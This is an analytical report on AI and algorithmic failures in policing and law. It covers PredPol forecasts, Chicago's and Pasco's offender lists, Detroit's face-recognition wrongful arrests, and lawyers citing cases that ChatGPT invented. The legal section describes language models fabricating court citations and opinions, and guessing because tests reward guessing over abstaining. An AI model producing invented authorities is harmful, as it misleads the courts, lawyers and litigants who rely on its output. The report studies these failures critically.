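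Dropping such software would not necessarily end the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared predictive models with *hot spots policing*, in which police use simpler statistics to find places with a lot of past crime, and found a similar feedback problem in both. The predictive models were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse in the long run. In some versions, the bias led to too many patrols in white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

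### Forecasts for Plainfield

Feedback matters less if the forecasts are useless anyway. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, with police reports from February 25 to December 18, 2018. The software made about 80 forecasts a day, each for one type of crime in one box during a shift of just over 11 hours.

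A forecast counted as correct only if it matched the type, place and time of a reported crime. The Markup left out the 129 forecasts for boxes that an officer had visited during the shift. If police visit a box and no crime follows, there is no way to tell from the records whether the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. Of the 38 jurisdictions, only Plainfield provided enough patrol data to make this correction.

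Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one category, and 0.1% for burglary.

Such low figures partly reflect how rare the crimes were. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in nearly ten months, or about one a day, while the software made 80 forecasts a day. Even if it had predicted every crime, with one correct forecast for each, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been correct. It actually predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%.

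The Markup concludes that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but does not calculate how often random guesses would match a crime. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the 600-by-600-foot boxes The Markup used for matching. The city had 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. As a rough estimate, a randomly placed box would therefore match one of them 0.05% of the time.

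| Type of crime | Unpatrolled forecasts | Correct forecasts | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 | About 3 |
| Burglary | About 10,100 | About 8 | About 4 |

The comparison with darts is roughly fair for burglary but not for robbery and assault, where the software did about 12 times better than chance. The burglary score may be too low. Jabri found that people often report burglaries long after they happen, so some correct forecasts could have failed to match the recorded time.

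Beating chance is a low standard, however, because crime is concentrated in a few places that officers usually know. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department raised this, the company replied that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

In Plainfield, the forecasts had little chance to help or harm anyone. Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officials said any visits to the boxes were coincidences. Yet Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The city paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to pay $15,500 for a second.

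### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the software against human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and an analyst marked boxes of the same size on separate maps. A random draw then decided which map officers would get, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days and three types of crime: burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

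In the Southwest division, Mohler and colleagues also checked each method on days when officers did not have its map. They report that the algorithm's boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes, or 4.7%, while the analyst's contained 2.1% and random boxes would have contained 1.0%. These percentages are shares of crimes predicted, so they can't be compared directly with Plainfield's, which is the share of forecasts that were correct. The algorithm made 4,680 forecasts, 40 a day for 117 days, and only about 1% were correct, which is closer to Plainfield's result. In both places, the forecasts did better than chance even though almost none of the boxes contained the predicted crime.

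The result for crime prevention is less certain. When divisions used the algorithm's maps, they had about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the boxes. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a drop of 7.4%. The same calculation for the analysts' maps gave a drop of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

These results do not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts. One result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when chance could easily explain the difference between them. Judging by the published figures, a gap this large would appear about 44% of the time if the two kinds of map worked equally well. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. Yet CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that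 rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' maps.

The 7.4% figure may be too high. The trial randomly assigned the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited boxes when they were free, and they were probably busier answering calls on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. This problem affects both kinds of map, so comparing them is more reliable than looking at either alone, but that comparison was inconclusive.

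The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and five of the seven authors, including these two, held stock in the company. The other two worked for police forces in the study. The paper discloses this. Anyone's influence on the results was limited because the draw was random and the officers did not know its outcome.

Jabri's study, done independently of the company, supports the claim that sending police to PredPol's boxes reduces serious crime there, but it does not compare the boxes with ones that an analyst would have chosen. Trials of other forecasting systems have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no evidence of a reduction, and one in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-term ones. Police in the Pittsburgh trial made only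 four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so patrols can apparently prevent crime without many arrests.

### Who dropped it and what remains

The Los Angeles police, who had helped develop PredPol, stopped using it in the spring of 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, cited the cost. A year earlier, the police commission's inspector general, Mark Smith, had found the department's data too unreliable to judge whether the software worked. Plainfield and Elgin dropped it too. By 2022, Geolitica was also selling cheaper packages without automated daily patrol guidance, and the police in San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest.

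When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking planned to use some of Geolitica's algorithms but said it had not bought the code that predicted crime. It had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting system, in 2018. HunchLab's developer had excluded drug crimes and prostitution, because records of them depend heavily on whom police choose to target, and had spread the forecasts out so that patrols would not concentrate in one neighbourhood. It is unclear whether these measures made patrols fairer.

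Forecasting by place has outlasted PredPol. By 2017, about a third of large American police agencies used predictive software, according to a report funded by the Justice Department, but there appears to be no comparable count for 2026. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018 without first studying how the tools might behave there over time. Newark, New Jersey, has used a different method, *risk terrain modelling*, which looks for features of a place that may encourage crime. The analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

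## Police lists of people expected to offend

Police in Chicago and in Pasco County, Florida, tried to forecast who would be involved in crime, whereas PredPol forecast where it would happen. Chicago's Strategic Subject List began in 2013 with 426 people, and by 2018 almost 400,000 had a score. An evaluation of the first version found no effect on gun violence, but police were more likely to arrest people on the list for shootings than similar people who were not on it. In Pasco, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people who scored enough points on a scoring sheet, and the sheriff settled a lawsuit over those visits in 2024. The European Union has banned some predictions of this kind since February 2025.

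### What went into Chicago's score

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the Chicago police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which predicted who would be murdered rather than who would commit murder. It drew on research showing that people are in more danger if killers have targeted their associates.

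The model used only two inputs, the number of first-degree and second-degree links a person had to homicide victims through past arrests. Suppose police once arrested Adam and Ben together, and someone later killed Ben. Adam has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police also once arrested Carl with Adam, Carl has a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve in which every extra link added more risk than the one before. For people with many links, the curve produced risks thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders and colleagues thought these figures were more likely a product of the curve than accurate estimates, and the developers capped them at "500+".

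Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used:

- the person's age at their latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- how often they had been shot or seriously assaulted
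- their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling

The sixth and last version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. An officer could not tell from the score whether a person was likely to shoot someone or to get shot, though the two call for very different responses.

### The RAND evaluation

Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied the first year of the list. They found that headquarters gave district commanders the names but almost no instructions. Most commanders told officers to make more contact with listed people, by going to their homes or approaching them in the street. One of the 22 districts sent its commander and someone from a non-profit to warn people that they were in danger. More than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police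 performance meetings did not mention the list.

To measure the list's effect, the researchers needed to compare the people on it with similar people who were not. Such people existed because police staff had reviewed the model's output and left out some people with high scores. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and links. The listed people still had somewhat higher scores, so they adjusted for that too.

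Over the next year, being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. After the list came out, the city had about four fewer murders a month. But the researchers found a similar or larger fall when they repeated the calculation with a false start date in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun before the list.

Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, the only significant difference in gun crime. That figure rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The police suggested that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting happened. If so, the list may have helped to solve shootings, or it may have drawn suspicion to people the model had picked out as potential victims. The study can't establish which, or rule out that the extra police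 attention made some people more violent. Later versions counted arrests for violence, so such arrests could also have raised a person's score, creating a feedback loop like the one in place-based forecasts.

The evaluation is stronger evidence against how police used this list than against the idea of such a list. Officers had so little to offer the people they visited that even perfect predictions might not have prevented a shooting.

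### Why most people on a good list are never involved

In that first year, 3 of the 426 people on the list were murdered. That rate, 0.7%, was more than 200 times the rate among Chicagoans without a criminal record. The people on the list were therefore in real danger, but more than 99% of them survived the year, and 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list.

A low base rate makes this hard to avoid. Suppose 100,000 people in a city have arrest records, and 200 of them will be involved in a shooting next year. A model that flags 80% of those 200 and only 2% of everyone else would perform far better than most of the medical models did.

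| | Involved in a shooting | Not involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,996 | 2,156 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 97,804 | 97,844 |

Only 7% of the people on this list will be involved in a shooting that year. To raise that share to half, the model could wrongly flag at most 160 of the 99,800 people who won't be involved, or 0.16%.

A shorter list of only the highest scorers is more accurate. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' claim that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. About seven in ten were not, and how much that matters depends on what the police do with the list. Offering 100 people help with work or housing to reach the 29 at risk could be money well spent, but treating all 100 as suspects would harm the other 71.

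### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

Chicago later scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, and someone arrested for speeding could be among them. A person who had been shot but never arrested could not be scored, because the police had no identification number for victims.

The inspector general found that all sworn officers could see the scores, whether or not their work required it. From March 2015, officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports. The department used them to help choose people for visits that offered social services, but district commanders could also use them to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Police policy allowed harsher charges if someone who had been visited was arrested again. The models counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so a person could face these consequences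 partly because of a charge that prosecutors had dropped.

The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept the same score. Few officers understood what a score meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed only 16% as members.

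When RAND published its evaluation, the police replied that they were already using version five. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five, according to the inspector general. As of August 2019, the department had not received the model from the institute that built it. It shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, a month after federal funding ended.

### Pasco's scoring sheet

Pasco County, north of Tampa, has about 500,000 residents. Its sheriff, Chris Nocco, took office in 2011 promising to stop crime before it happened, and his office began listing "prolific offenders" in 2015. CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), a civil-rights group's court filing, reproduces the office's 2018 manual, which sets out the points:

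| Offence | Points for an arrest | Points for being a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide, racketeering, human trafficking, or violent crime with a firearm | 5 | 2.5 |
| Other priority violent crime, or an armed or aggravated burglary or vehicle theft | 4 | 2 |
| Other burglary or vehicle theft | 3 | 1.5 |
| Grand theft, most drug offences and some others | 2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 1 | 0 |

Only people with at least two arrests for priority offences qualified, and only the most serious charge from each arrest counted. Gang members got 10% more points. People also got extra points for missing a court date, violating probation or appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. The manual does not specify how many points these added.

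Suppose police have arrested a 16-year-old twice for breaking into cars and suspect him of two more break-ins. He gets 3 points for each arrest and 1.5 for each suspected break-in, so a third of his 9 points come from offences for which he was not arrested. A man with a single arrest, for armed robbery, would not qualify.

Every three months a computer produced a pool of about 1,800 people, and analysts reviewed it to choose the top 100. The analysts and commanders also picked "Top 5" offenders without using the points, choosing people they considered central to criminal networks.

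### Home visits and code citations

The manual required deputies to visit each listed person at least once a quarter and to arrest them for any crime. Its justification was *focused deterrence*, the theory that people will stop offending if police warn them personally that punishment is certain and offer them help. In Pasco, the help was a card with contact details for 20 local services. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, called the programme "junk science and bad policing".

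The Tampa Bay Times investigation *Targeted* counted more than 12,500 visits by Pasco deputies in five years and 946 people on the lists. At least one in ten of those listed was under 18. Deputies went to see Rio Wojtecki, 15, at least 21 times in about four months, although his only arrest was for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend almost a year earlier. He is the best-known target of Pasco's algorithm, but he was listed as a "Top 5" offender, a group that staff chose by judgement rather than by score. The sheriff's office said he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied.

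When families would not cooperate, deputies looked for violations of local property rules. They wrote citations for overgrown grass and missing house numbers, and one mother got a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal who was suing the sheriff's office, said his team measured grass with a tape measure. Some people failed to pay their fines, which could lead to an arrest warrant. Most of the families the newspaper interviewed described harassment, but two parents said they appreciated the deputies' help with their teenagers.

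The sheriff's office pointed out that burglaries, thefts and car thefts had fallen since 2011, but this is poor evidence that the scoring worked. They had fallen by similar amounts in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. The office argued in its published response to the investigation that neighbouring forces had succeeded with the same philosophy, but four of them told the newspaper that they did not use algorithms to identify priority offenders.

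### What the sheriff conceded

Four residents sued in March 2021, represented by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's announcement of the settlement, quotes a deputy who wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". In 2023 the sheriff's office told the court that it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

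The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. Wilson writes that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution in three ways. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) is more qualified. It states that deputies' visits, some of them at night, went beyond the right anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with the residents' family relationships and liberty. It also states that the sheriff "denies liability" and that the court had found the written policies constitutional on their face. The trial would have decided whether deputies had applied those policies unconstitutionally to these four people.

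The residents received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund and had to pay their own legal costs. The sheriff promised never to restart a similar programme, and the court can enforce that promise. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought a separate case, a Florida appeals court ruled that his office had broken the law by withholding records about the programme.

### How much of this was AI

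Chicago's first model was machine learning only in a minimal sense. Its developers chose two inputs and fitted a curve to past murders, so the data determined how much each link counted. In Pasco, people wrote the weights into a manual. A lawyer for the residents called the system a "glorified Excel spreadsheet". Nothing in the manual suggests that the office adjusted the weights according to who went on to offend.

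Others called it AI, including Boing Boing's *Florida cops use AI to target people* (2021). The AI Incident Database has an entry on Chicago's list and a news report on Pasco's. In 2023, the sheriff's office denied that it had ever done predictive policing "in any way, shape or form" (Brewminate reprints the statement), but Nocco had told reporters in 2011 that data would predict who was likely to commit crimes.

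Pasco is therefore a failure of scoring people by formula, not of machine learning, so it isn't evidence of how trained models go wrong in a new setting. The harm came from what deputies did to people on the list, and a better model would have changed which homes the deputies visited but not their orders.

### The European ban and its gaps

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

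The ban does not cover software that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, a detective could use AI to analyse the phone records of a robbery suspect whom a witness had identified. The Act's preamble also exempts tools that do not profile individuals, such as those that look for suspicious transactions by companies. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, like PredPol's, either.

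The word "solely" is open to interpretation. Chicago's police could have pointed out that staff reviewed the first list before sending it to commanders. Whether that is enough should depend on if the reviewers had real evidence about each person or just approved the model's choices. Systems that fall outside the ban this way count as high-risk under the Act and are subject to requirements such as human oversight, which take effect later than the ban.

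Pasco's scoring sheet would probably fall outside both sets of rules, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. European data-protection law would still apply to it.

### Lists in Britain in 2025 and 2026

Britain is outside the EU, and its police and government have continued to develop such predictions. In April 2025 the civil-liberties group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, studying whether more data could better identify people likely to kill. The ministry said the work was for research only and aimed to improve existing risk assessments of people on probation. London's Metropolitan Police runs a programme called V100, which ranks the men who pose the greatest danger to women so that detectives can concentrate on them. In January 2026 Andy Marsh, the head of the College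 of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, described plans to use predictive tools against the 1,000 men most dangerous to women.

The police defend these lists by arguing that a few people cause a large share of the harm and that officers can't watch everyone. Pasco's manual claimed that about 6% of criminals commit 60% of crime. Officers also kept informal lists of suspects long before they had software, and a written formula is at least easier to check than a hunch. The case for a list is stronger for V100 than it was for Chicago's later scores. Men whom several women have reported for violence are much more likely to offend again than people with any arrest in the past four years, so a list of these men should include fewer people who pose no danger. The list would still depend on who reports violence and whom the police believe.

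## Two well-known failures that kept recurring

Some AI failures continued after they had become famous. Detroit police's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition search made national news in June 2020. In February 2023 the same department wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff after another face-recognition search. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. By late November 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court decisions about AI-invented material. AI use also grew, so the number of decisions can't show whether lawyers became more or less careful.

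### Three arrests by Detroit police

Police use face recognition to identify the person in a picture, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photograph on file, and returns the closest matches.

In May 2019 someone snatched a phone from a Detroit teacher and threw it. A facial recognition search led police to Michael Oliver, and the teacher picked his photograph from a line-up. Police arrested him that July. The case collapsed because Oliver had tattoos on his arms and the man in the teacher's video did not.

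Williams's case began when someone stole watches from a shop. The software wrongly flagged his driver's licence photograph, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. A security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, then picked him from a line-up. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his home in suburban Farmington Hills, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face-recognition match.

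Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking. The software had matched a woman on a petrol station's video to an old police photograph of Woodruff, and the victim picked that photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. Oliver, Williams and Woodruff are all Black.

| Person | Arrest | First wide publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | July 2020 |
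| Robert Williams | January 2020 | June 2020 |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | August 2023 |

Publicity could not have prevented Williams's arrest, because the press had not yet reported Oliver's. Only Woodruff was arrested after the problem was widely known.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

A line-up is supposed to test a detective's suspicion against a witness's memory. Detectives put the suspect's photograph among photographs of several people they know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that normally counts as new evidence.

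A witness's identification of a suspect in a line-up is much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. If one person in a million resembles the culprit closely enough to fool a witness, a database of ten million people contains about ten of them, and the search is designed to find them. The other people in the line-up usually share only general features with the culprit, such as age and build, so an innocent suspect may look more like the culprit than anyone else there.

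Suppose a detective thinks a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt to 93%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the chance to only 58%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases, and a judge reading the warrant application can't tell which case applies unless the detective explains how the search worked.

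The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group that represented Williams, calls this procedure a "rigged lineup" in *Facial Recognition* and blames it for every wrongful arrest from face recognition in Detroit. The lineup added even less in the contractor's case, because she was comparing Williams's photograph with the same video that police had already searched.

### The settlement and later arrests

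According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawsuit against the city alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that Detroit had no face recognition policy or training for officers when it ran the search. In September 2019, the city adopted a policy that treated a match only as a lead. But detectives could still go straight from a match to a line-up until August 2023, days after Woodruff sued.

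In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000. ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) contains no admission of liability but obliges Detroit to enforce a new police directive on face recognition. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.
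- They may not hold a line-up based only on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must have training, including on the software's higher error rate for people of colour.
- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Examiners must also disclose anything that made a search less reliable. The second rule is the most important because it applies before a witness sees the photograph. Williams said another such arrest in Detroit was now "far less likely", according to Metro Times, though the ACLU still wants a ban.

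It is unclear whether he was right. The audit's findings do not appear to be public, and a period without newly reported arrests would prove little, since the three known ones took between five months and a year to reach the press. Those three were also Detroit's only known cases in about four years before 2024, so a few years without one could be luck.

The settlement does not bind police elsewhere, where wrongful arrests have continued. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, reports more than a dozen in recent years. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial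 recognition mistake*.

A case from Florence, Kentucky, suggests that a written rule is not enough. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, although he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, department policy already barred officers from identifying a suspect from a face recognition match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective, at this stage, the immunity that often protects officials from paying damages. If that ruling stands, detectives who rely on a match without checking it could be personally liable.

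### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury. His lawyers had limited access to a legal research service, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

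On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed the $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for failing to check the cases and for choosing to "double down", as well as for the original mistake.

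Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example. The two main American legal research services then copied its full text into their databases, with links to more invented cases, and took a few days to remove it (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

A language model produces this kind of falsehood, often called a *hallucination*, because it writes text that is likely to follow the text before it. Legal citations have a regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model that has seen many of them can produce a plausible new one without looking anything up.

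*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research by Adam Kalai and colleagues on why models guess when they don't know the answer. Developers usually train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Suppose a model is 20% sure of a citation, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better not to guess.

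Demir tested this with 1,670 passages from court opinions. Six language models had to choose what an earlier case had decided from a list that left out the correct answer but included "none of these". The models picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time.

Connecting a model to real case law reduces the problem but does not remove it. Demir cites tests of older systems in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

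### What the number of court cases can show

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the blogger Willison (2025) says he was naive to predict in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Charlotin's database suggests why this was naive. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which this was only alleged.

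Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American decisions that involved a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Worldwide, Charlotin had recorded 1,390 decisions from 2026 by November 23, compared with 944 from all earlier years.

But the worldwide number has been falling during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 decisions for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, though the study predates the newest ones.

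Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database had 690 entries in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It now has 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added most of the other 254 retroactively. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

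Better detection could explain part of the earlier rise, since Charlotin started the database only in April 2025. eDiscovery Today objects that better searching would also have turned up many more decisions from 2023 and 2024. That is a good argument that Charlotin didn't simply get better at finding decisions, but judges and opposing lawyers may still have become better at spotting fake citations. A fake that nobody noticed in 2024 would have led to no decision for Charlotin to find later.

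### The missing denominator

Researchers can't tell whether lawyers became more careful, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, including those with no mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a partial substitute, a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. Detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-written in 2023 and about 18% in 2026.

American decisions involving lawyers rose about 90-fold between 2023 and October 2026, five times the 18-fold rise in flagged text. This doesn't show whether lawyers became more careful, less careful or neither. There were only four decisions in 2023, and much of the 1% could be false alarms by the detector, in which case AI use grew more than 18-fold. Complaints also cite fewer cases than legal briefs, where most invented citations would do damage.

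The current rate is roughly one known incident for every 400 civil cases that lawyers file in federal court. About two-thirds of the American decisions come from federal courts, according to UNC Law Library, so about 240 of the 361 lawyer cases from 2026 would be federal. Lawyers file about 30,600 federal civil cases a quarter, based on figures from Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*. At that pace, they would have filed about 95,000 over the same period. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." The true rate must be higher, because courts don't catch every fake or write about every one they catch. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that it is probably far higher, since nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI for legal research.

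People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American decisions, or 59%, but filed only about 17% of federal civil cases after ChatGPT's release. That share was 11% before, so some of the rise in invented citations may come from people who would not have gone to court without a chatbot. People without lawyers are less likely than lawyers to have heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, and many can't afford the services that would let them check a case.

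### Rules, checks and penalties

Before ChatGPT existed, a binding rule already made American lawyers responsible for the contents of any federal court filing they signed. They also faced penalties. Of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, 116 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of money owed, including fines and the other side's legal fees. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.

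Liu and colleagues report that courts have become harsher because lighter penalties did not stop the practice. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer the same month for lying about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

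Yet even a personal warning can fail. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that it would not happen again and then cited more invented cases. Penalties deter only people who suspect that their citations might be false, and invented citations look real. They are also less of a deterrent to people who represent themselves, because those people have no licence to lose.

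Courts mostly lacked a check on citations before a judge read the filing. Florida's supreme court moved towards one in May 2026 by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed a similar rule. But both rules depend on the person who signs the filing, as the older rule did.

Detroit had nearly the opposite problem. A magistrate had to approve a warrant before an arrest, but could judge only what the detective disclosed. The penalty fell mainly on the city, which paid Williams four years after his arrest. The settlement added a specific, court-enforceable ban that applies before a line-up. The ban was also easier to impose, because one police department controls all the detectives who might break it, while no single body controls everyone who uses a chatbot to write to a court.

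Courts could still add an automatic check. The non-profit Free Law Project has offered software since 2024 that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million real ones (Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). If clerks ran it on every new filing, they could catch most wholly invented cases within minutes. The software would not catch a real case cited for a point it does not support, so someone would still have to read the cases. Demir counts such citations in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026.

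## What the failures have in common

Most of these systems did well at the task their developers tested or designed them for, but people then relied on them for a somewhat different one. The table compares the cases but omits nH Predict because no test of that software is public.

| System | What developers tested or designed it for | What differed in use | Who could have known beforehand | What ended or changed the use |
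|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google eye screening | Grading readable, stored photographs | Bad lighting, slow connections, a journey for each refused photograph | Google, from its own count of unreadable photographs | New referral rule; use continued |
| Epic sepsis model | Matching hospitals' billing records | Staff needed a warning before they suspected sepsis | Epic; any hospital that tested it on its own records | Revised model in 2022; many hospitals kept the old one |
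| Impact Pro | Predicting next year's spending | Hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients | Optum; any hospital that compared scores with illness | New York regulators demanded proof of fairness |
| Uber test car | Mapped routes, with an operator as backup | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk, an operator looking down | Uber, whose operators often met such pedestrians | A death |
| Cruise taxi | Pulling over after a collision | A person under the car | Cruise, when it planned for collisions | Loss of its California permit |
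| Waymo taxi | Stopping for school buses | A software update changed its predictions | Waymo, by testing the updated parts together | Recall; service continued |
| Tesla Autopilot | Highways, with an attentive driver | Side roads, crossing traffic, inattentive drivers | Tesla, whose manual warned against such roads | Recall for a software update |
| PredPol | Predicting recorded crime | Records that depend on patrols and on who calls the police | The company and its police customers | Los Angeles cited cost; the company closed |
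| Chicago's list | Fitting a curve to past murders | Officers had little to offer the people listed | The police department | End of federal funding |
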